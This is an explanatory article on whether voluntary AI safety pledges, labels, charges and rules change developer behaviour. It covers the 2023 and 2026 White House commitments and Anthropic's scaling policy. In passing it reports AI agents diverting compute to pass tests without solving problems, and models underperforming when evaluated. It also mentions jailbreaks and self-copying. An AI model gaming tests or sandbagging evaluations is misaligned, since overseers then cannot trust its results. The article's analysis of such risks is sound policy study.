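# Effectiveness of voluntary commitments and market incentives for AI safety

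## How promises, labels, prices and rules change what a company does

A voluntary commitment on AI safety is a public promise by a company to act in a certain way, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, withhold them. Market incentives are the rewards and losses a company receives from customers, investors, insurers and employees because of how it acts. Governments have stronger tools: they can put a price on harm, as a carbon tax does with each tonne of greenhouse gas, or require a practice by law and punish companies that don't comply. All of these can change what a company does, but they differ in how much of the harm they make the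 company bear.

### Who pays for safety and who benefits

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model pays the engineers and waits a month longer for its revenue. If the testing catches a dangerous flaw, most of the people who escape harm have no connection to the company. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who neither cause it nor pay for the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a system that helps someone make intimate images of another person without consent, which imposes a cost on the victim that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Companies have least reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

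*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the more mundane of these harms: carbon emissions, water depletion, electronic waste and the time people spend checking whether cheap machine-made content is true. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, raised an extreme one. The participant said a developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy, yet would face no liability if the same AI caused human extinction, and called this "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one expert's opinion, not a finding of the panel, but the problem it describes limits any attempt to put a price on harm.

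Markets impose some discipline, since an AI model that misbehaves costs its owner money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses an economic model to examine how far this discipline goes. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert part of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Diversion reduces the amount of useful AI work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because the agent puts some value on profit, it diverts less than it otherwise would. But diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that hits every firm. Each investor in AI capacity accounts for its own exposure to that loss but treats the probability as fixed, even though investors collectively determine it. In the simplest version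 of the model, which has one sector, the economy can end up with so much AI capacity that a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

That conclusion about overinvestment does not hold in every case. In a two-sector example, Pinter found too little investment in one of the sectors. The size of the problem is also uncertain. Pinter asked AI models for plausible parameter values for the one-sector economy, and their central answers implied relatively little diversion for now. Like the investor, firms in general count the losses they expect to suffer but leave out the risk they add for everyone else.

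### One safety measure under each instrument

A safety measure might cost a developer $10 million and reduce expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) by $50 million. Without the measure, the company would have borne $5 million of that harm through repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would have borne the remaining $45 million. Adopting the measure would therefore leave the company $5 million worse off, even though society as a whole would gain $40 million.

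If a rival skips the measure, releases its product sooner and takes business worth 8, the company that keeps its promise loses 13. The rival is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint, or from an industry's good name, without bearing the cost.

Free riding can keep companies from being careful even when all of them would prefer a careful industry. Suppose an accident at either developer frightens customers away from both, so that 6 of the 45 falls on its rival. If both adopt the measure, each loses 5 on its own and gains 6 from the other's, ending 1 ahead of where it would be if neither had adopted it. But if the other company adopts, skipping brings 14 (the 6 plus the 8) instead of 1, and if the other skips, skipping brings 0 instead of a loss of 13. A promise alone changes none of these figures, so each company still does better by skipping.

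The table shows how much the company gains or loses by adopting the measure instead of skipping it. R is the extra revenue from buyers who reward a safety label. P is the penalty for breaking a rule when inspectors catch one violation in ten.

| Instrument | No business at stake | Rival takes business worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | −5 | −13 |
| Label | R − 5 | R − 13 |
| Charge for the 45 that falls on others | +40 | +32 |
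| Rule with 10% detection | P/10 − 5 | P/10 − 13 |

A label works only if R is greater than 5, or greater than 13 when the rival is competing for the same customers. Buyers who care only about their own safety will pay only to avoid harm to themselves. If customers bear 4 of the 45 in harm, the company earns at most 4 from such buyers, even when the label is accurate and everyone believes it, and the measure still loses money. Any further revenue has to come from customers willing to pay to protect other people.

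A charge changes the company's incentive much more. If the company must pay for the 45 whenever it skips the measure, adopting it costs 10 and saves 50, a net gain of 40 for the company as well as for society. If the charge also applies to the rival, the rival has the same reason to adopt, and the 8 no longer matters. The charge doesn't have to be exactly 45 for the company to adopt this measure. Anything above 5 is enough without a rival, and anything above 13 is enough with a rival that doesn't adopt. But a low charge won't lead the company to adopt some costlier measures that would still be worth having. A measure that cost 30 for the same reduction in harm would need a charge above 25, even without a rival.

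A charge for harm works only if someone can measure the harm and the company can pay. Legal liability is such a charge, imposed after the harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that liability may fall short for AI because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and because responsibility is spread across the developer, the builder of the application, the business that deploys it and the user. If courts traced one harm in four, the expected charge would drop from 45 to 11.25, which outweighs a loss of 5 but not one of 13. Liability fails altogether for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

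A rule's deterrent effect is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it. At a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of 50 costs the company 5 on average, so the penalty must exceed 50 to make compliance the less expensive choice. If breaking the rule also wins the company the 8, the penalty must exceed 130. Better inspection can substitute for bigger fines. At a 50% chance of detection, the thresholds fall to 10 and 26. Making the company face the whole 45 through fines alone would require a penalty of 450 at a 10% chance of detection.

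Unlike a charge, a rule also depends on the lawmaker knowing that the measure is worth its cost. If the measure had cost 60, a well-enforced rule would have made society 10 worse off, while a company facing the charge would have paid the 45 and not taken the measure.

### What buyers can and cannot see

The label calculation assumed that buyers know which product is safer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when only the seller knows. Suppose the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to find a buyer. But at any price up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth that price or less will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then half the price, so buyers value them at only three-quarters of the price. Above 2, every owner will sell, but buyers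 value the average car at only 1.5. So nobody trades. Even in a less drastic case, a seller who improves quality mostly raises the average by which buyers judge all sellers, so careless sellers share the reward.

Akerlof also described the remedies that markets develop: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again; and licences, such as those doctors hold. A brand name gives the seller a reason to maintain quality only if customers eventually notice when quality is poor. The owner of a bad car finds out within months, but the user of an AI model may never encounter the rare failure that a safety measure prevents, and may never hear of it if it harms someone else.

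Economists separate goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying and can judge wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for those a buyer can't fully judge even after using them. Car repair is a standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. The term also covers products that differ in how they were made, such as tuna caught without harming dolphins. AI safety is closer to the tuna example, because two models may serve a customer equally well even if only one of the developers tested for dangerous abilities.

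A third-party audit, in which a body the company does not control examines its practices, can supply some of the information that outsiders lack, but not information that the developer also lacks. Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market know the quality of their cars, whereas AI developers may not fully know what their models can do. Developers know far more than outsiders about their training data and internal test results, but current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than in other settings.

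In an experiment reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), 936 participants played sellers and consumers in sixteen versions of a market. Each consumer needed either a high or a low quality of service, and only the seller learned which. The versions differed in whether sellers had to deliver sufficient quality (liability), whether they could charge only for the quality they had delivered (verifiability), whether consumers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether consumers could choose among several sellers (competition). Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, verifiability at best a small one, and reputation little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently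 delivered too little. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods that buyers can judge after use, where reputation helped and competition helped more.

The result favours liability over reputation, but liability in the experiment made it impossible for a seller to deliver too little, which no court achieves. The experiment also made reputation more effective than it would be for many AI harms. The victim was always the customer, who could at least tell from the payoff that something had gone wrong, whereas people harmed by an AI system who aren't customers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

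### Why companies promise anyway

None of this explains why a company would volunteer to lose 5, let alone 13. The obvious motive is reputation, but a good one may have little effect on consumers. Neil Malhotra, a political economist writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), noted some evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility. Also, when outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps a commitment, it gains as much reputation from announcing the commitment as from keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

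Employees are better placed to see what a company does, and some will accept lower pay or stay longer if they can act on their concerns. In de Bettignies and Robinson's theory, firms capture part of the value created when they let socially responsible employees correct social ills. If the company in the example saved 6 in pay and recruitment this way, it would be 1 ahead after adopting the measure, as long as no rival took its business. The theory also implies that corporate responsibility can lower social welfare as well as raise it, because a firm may find it profitable to lobby for inefficient rules and then collect the surplus from acting responsibly under them.

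Regulatory threat, the prospect of a law if voluntary action fails, can also give a company a reason to keep a promise. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled consumers who must spend money and effort to organise and press for a law. Firms can prevent such a campaign by restraining themselves enough that it is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose a law would cost the company 30 and keeping the promise makes the law 20 percentage points less likely. Keeping the promise is then worth 6, again slightly more than the loss of 5. The paper also found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by rising membership in conservation groups, led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. This measure is indirect, and growing membership could also reflect changes in what customers or neighbours would tolerate.

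On this account, companies change what they do because of the threat of regulation, and they respond to it by making a pledge. A pledge may therefore weaken the threat that produced it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This gives companies a reason to recruit their rivals, since a company that stays out benefits from the delay in legislation without committing to anything, and may weaken the effect for the rest.

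Whether a voluntary pledge benefits society depends on what law, if any, would have passed without it. If a pledge yields 40 units of benefit but prevents a law that would have yielded 100, society is 60 units worse off. If the law would have been clumsy, or would never have passed, society may be better off with the pledge. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical article on activism and self-regulation, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

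The threat of a law can also make careful firms hold back. If a company can cut harm cheaply, doing so visibly reveals its low costs. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that the company then risks becoming a target for stringent enforcement if a law passes. Blending in with the industry may be safer. However, a company that has already adopted the measure has a reason to want a law requiring it of everyone, because the law would win back the 8 it is losing to its rival. Such a company may use a pledge to shape the coming law around what it already does.

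### How to tell whether a promise changed anything

Any pledge, label, price or rule should be judged by its additionality, which is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without it. Researchers have to estimate this because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the easy comparisons are misleading.

The most common mistake in evaluating a pledge is to overlook selection, the possibility that companies already causing less harm are more likely to sign. For example, if harm per company fell from 25 to 20 among signatories and from 65 to 60 among other companies, both groups improved by 5, and there is no sign that the pledge added anything. The less harmful companies found it cheaper to sign. Comparing the two groups only after the pledge would make it seem to have reduced harm by 40 per company. Comparing signatories before and after would attribute their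 improvement of 5 to the pledge, which is also wrong if the whole industry was improving for other reasons. Better studies compare changes in both groups, or look for something that pushed some companies to join but didn't otherwise affect their conduct. Even these studies can mislead if the companies that signed were already planning to improve faster.

Companies that sign AI pledges may already differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to tell what the pledges change. Wang and colleagues found that companies which signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher on their public record of meeting them. Signing early may have changed those companies, or the companies with the largest safety programmes may have been the first that the White House invited and the readiest to agree. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend that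 companies publish what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed their practices. Public documents are also an imperfect guide to conduct, because a company may protect its models well without publishing how.

Keeping a promise is also different from reducing harm. A developer can promise to publish its test results, do so, and release the model whatever they show. Another can promise to halve a risk but cut it by only a third, which breaks the promise but does more good than the first developer did. A kept promise can also move harm elsewhere. If customers leave the careful company in the example for its rival and take a fifth of the risky uses with them, 10 of the 50 in prevented harm comes back through the rival's product. Economists call this effect leakage.

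Researchers can estimate how a carbon price affected emissions because emissions are measured in tonnes, but AI safety has no such unit. They can count tests, published reports and delayed releases, but companies and governments collect too little information on incidents to show how far those practices reduce risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For the gravest harms, years without a disaster would prove little even with better data. If a measure cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, a decade would most likely pass without one whether or not the measure was in place.

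## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven companies made the first major set of AI safety promises to a government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments sought by President Biden's White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product, bringing the total to 16. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments. In September 2026 Trump signed a new, much shorter pledge with the heads of six companies, five of which had signed the earlier commitments.

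### The eight commitments

The table gives the substance of each 2023 commitment and the average score that Wang and colleagues later gave the 16 companies for it.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous flaws | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards | 53% |
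| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Content provenance | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests | 64% |
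| Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and other harms, and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education | 35% |

The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so a company behind the leaders could have released several models that the pledge did not cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

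The White House created no procedure for monitoring the companies, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. The three-page document also did not specify how much of each activity would be enough. For example, companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how long they would test them or what they would do if the testers found a problem.

That vagueness mattered within a year. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said most of them were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites his example of bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such programmes but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Their programmes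 arguably still complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues attempted the first comprehensive check. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the White House document. The commitment on weight security, for example, became three questions: whether the company describes how it secures its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total.

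The researchers relied only on what each company had disclosed by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two of them scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which suggests that even a company trying to comply could not have been sure what compliance meant.

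The average company scored 53% in the full text of the study, the version used here, and 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on weight security. Both abstracts report an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but the results section gives 22.9%. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, is among the 11 zeros in the text but has full marks in the chart of scores. With Palantir at zero, the companies total 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%; with Palantir at full marks, they total 11 points, or 23%, and ten companies are at zero. On either count, few companies had published much about how they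 would stop someone from stealing a model.

The companies disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their safety testing. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company wants customers to know. Only five published the results of safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming across all the risk areas in the commitments, and only those two had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models.

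### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no company document good enough to show that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it and had good reason not to publish the evidence. For example, a detailed description of how it protects its model weights would help a thief. The pledge required publication under only one of its eight headings, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly.

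But secrecy cannot explain all the zero scores. At least one company met each weight-security indicator based on public documents, so some disclosure was possible. Eight companies also scored zero on third-party reporting, where secrecy makes little sense because a reward for reporting flaws attracts few reports if nobody knows about it.

A high score can also mislead. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-made content, but several had no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Companies also received credit for a relevant step even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

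Companies' documents and conduct differ most on commitments that a company can carry out badly and still describe. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed internal testing of GPT-4o through in a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper. The study's rules excluded such evidence, and a yes-or-no indicator could have captured little of it anyway.

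### Why the scores cannot show additionality

Even perfect scores would not have shown that the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, about 17 months after the first signatures. They had no scores from before July 2023, so their results do not distinguish practices a company adopted because of the pledge from those it already followed. They also did not score companies that never signed, which might have improved just as much.

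The differences among signatories don't show whether signing had an effect. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, and the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, which would make the difference a result of selection rather than of signing.

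Inflection's score supports the same conclusion. The company was the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and it scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed in September. The other six July signatories were the forum's six members and averaged 74%. One company is weak evidence, but signing early evidently did not guarantee a high score. The forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help them meet voluntary commitments, or it may have attracted the companies with the most safety staff.

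In May 2024, 16 companies signed a separate set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many of the same documents could fulfill both pledges, which makes it even harder to tell which pledge prompted them. Even a study that scored companies before and after signing, and compared them with companies that never signed, would measure disclosure more than safety.

The study is more useful as a guide to designing a pledge. It recommends three changes:

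- Commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had reached it.
- They should be targeted at particular companies or at a particular part of the industry. Several signatories of 2023 promised to protect model weights although they largely did not develop models.
- They should allow public verification, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment.

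Governments and companies have already taken steps like these. The White House's 2024 commitments against non-consensual sexual imagery set different duties for Meta and Microsoft because the two run different platforms. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches its commitments with the actions it has taken. The page gives only the company's own view of its compliance, but outsiders can use it to see where to look. Without such a record, companies can also grade themselves generously. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing facts about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public.

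### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The second White House pledge followed a run of security incidents involving AI and calls from several developers to slow the pace of new models. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both had signed the July 2023 pledge. Stan also relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it.

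Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four points at length. Each company is to:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into computer systems;
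2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that any problems are fixed;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. name an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that ignored the agreement would not be fined or lose a licence. Trump did suggest that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

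The new pledge is somewhat more precise than the old one. Anyone with access to a company can check whether it has an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, whereas nobody could say when a company had done enough to "protect children". The substantive requirements are as loose as before. Controls must be "robust", but the four points set no level of danger at which a company has to act and don't require it to delay a release if the controls fail, so a developer could carry out all four and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe.

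The pledge is also better targeted. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas the 2023 signatories also included software sellers and data firms. Nvidia is a partial exception, as it is best known for its chips, though it also makes models. However, the shorter list omits Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest companies in the industry. If customers cared more about price and speed than audits, these two could take business from the signatories while benefiting from any calm that the accord brought.

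The accord is weakest on public verification. Its four points have auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and do not require the company to publish the findings. The 2023 pledge included one commitment to report to the public. A score like that of Wang and colleagues would therefore be harder to compile for 2026 than for 2023, unless companies volunteer the information.

The old scores suggest roughly how much of the accord is new. Wang and colleagues had assessed five of the six signatories, all but xAI, and by the end of 2024 each of the five had published evidence of internal and external red-teaming. Some of the monitoring in the first point may therefore continue existing practice. The external audit goes further than red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because an auditor of controls should find out whether the company would notice misbehavior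 and whether anyone would then act.

That difference matters because a company can run tests and still overrule the people who run them. On the day of the signing, Duball notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had the highest score of any company on the 2023 commitments. An auditor with access to such emails, and a board committee that read the auditor's report, might have caught the problem, but a document describing the company's red-teaming would not have revealed it.

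### The deadlines of December 2026

The September text set no dates. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, supplied them. The group started work in October and told developers to report incidents, with the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. On 3 December it met representatives of the six signatories and agreed a timetable. The White House published the dates that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

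| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates had arrived by 6 December 2026, so there is no record of compliance yet. The timetable still makes the pledge more precise. In September a company could have said indefinitely that it was looking for an auditor. From January 2027 a reporter can ask whether it met the deadline for hiring one, so doing nothing would do more damage to its reputation.

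The reports disagree on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what penalty a company would face for missing one. Semafor, which first reported the meeting, described the underlying accord as nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Stan also treats the pledges as voluntary. For a company deciding how much to spend, the lack of a known penalty matters more than whether the deadlines are called binding.

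A larger gap is that the timetable sets no date by which the auditor must finish, and the published commitments don't settle what the audit must cover or who may read it. Companies must also hire the auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work with no agreed standard to audit against. The board committee responsible for reviewing compliance may meet before the auditor has found anything. The last item on the timetable is only an aim. A company could meet every deadline with a signed audit contract, a roadmap, a document it wrote itself and a scheduled meeting.

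Who counts as an auditor is also unsettled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Another practising auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), wants rules for the profession, arguing that careful firms need protection from careless ones that undercut them. Both have a commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, and accreditation rules would keep out some of its competitors.

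An audit is itself a credence good, because outsiders who read that a company passed usually can't tell how carefully the auditor checked. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody outside sees the work, a lenient auditor is cheaper and less troublesome than a strict one. Careful auditors, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's market, then have trouble charging for their higher quality. Published findings or a licensing body for auditors would reduce this problem, but the accord's four points provide for neither.

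### Paris and Dumfries House

On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also joined six countries in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the White House pledges. Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

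In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation drafted them after King Charles III had invited developers to a meeting in Scotland in October. The companies agree, for example, to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of it. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

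Both texts are less specific than the Joint Commitment, which includes December dates, and they make it harder to isolate the effect of any one pledge. If Anthropic publishes an outside test in 2027, the company might credit a pledge made in Washington, Paris or Dumfries House, or its own safety framework, which states what it tests for and how it will respond.

### A trial run for law, or a substitute

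Supporters of voluntary pledges mostly defend them as a first step. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the first White House commitments had been quicker and more flexible than legislation and had let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg called them a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. Wang and colleagues, though critical, grant that a voluntary scheme lets companies try different methods and think about more than their legal exposure.

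Supporters can make much the same case for the 2026 accord. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, which is faster than most legislatures act. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement "is a start" and not all the industry would ever do. The accord itself includes the possibility of turning its steps into law over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

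Critics doubt that self-regulation will work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. Duball, who quotes Pascal, also reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked.

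This weakens the argument from regulatory threat, at least for federal law, because the president who obtained the promises also opposed a law that might have enforced them. The task force's deadlines suggest that the administration can still apply pressure without such a law. It can summon companies, publish dates and embarrass those that fall behind. It is uncertain how long the administration would keep doing so, and companies can't be sure that the next president would care about an accord Trump signed.

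The pledge may also reduce demand for a law, as the modest environmental programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. No one has yet tested this for the Joint Commitment. The effect might be weaker here because Microsoft and Amazon are not part of it, and in those experiments the effect was strongest when a whole industry had joined.

The argument that the accord is a trial run is worth taking seriously, but a trial has to produce usable results. A lawmaker drafting an audit requirement would want to know what the audits cost, how much access the auditors had, what problems they found and whether the companies fixed them. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, said in 2024 that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would have to follow. The Joint Commitment provides for external assessments,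 but if the findings stay with the companies' boards, Congress will learn little more than that six companies hired auditors.

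## Promises to pause: Anthropic's policy and its rivals' from 2023 to 2026

None of the White House pledges specified a level of danger at which a company had to stop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to set one for itself. In September 2023, two months after signing the first pledge, it published a safety framework with a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later made similar promises. By the summer of 2026, all four companies had weakened or withdrawn theirs.

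### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer describes a dangerous ability in advance (the capability threshold), lists the safeguards that a model with that ability would need, and promises to stop if a model reaches the threshold before those safeguards are in place. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model that could do this would need filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and enough security to make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely.

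In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 was for harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess, and Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic did not yet know what level 4 should require, but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

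A model can become dangerous partway through training, so Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It also aimed to make the tests trigger a sixfold increase in effective compute before the real threshold, so that a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would still be below the threshold at the next.

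If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, the pause would last until the safeguards for containing the model were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

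Anthropic allowed itself an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception did not cover ordinary competition, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify catastrophic risk from its own.

### Looser terms as the threshold approached

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), made a pause less likely. If level 3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. It would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed. It would still pause the training of any equally capable model until level 3 security was in place.

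A new footnote also made the promise depend on competitors, widening an earlier exception for rogue states. If any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to the first version of its policy. Its page of past versions lists a few lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The lapses were small, and few companies publish such a list, but Anthropic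 was judging its own compliance with a rule that it had written and then relaxed.

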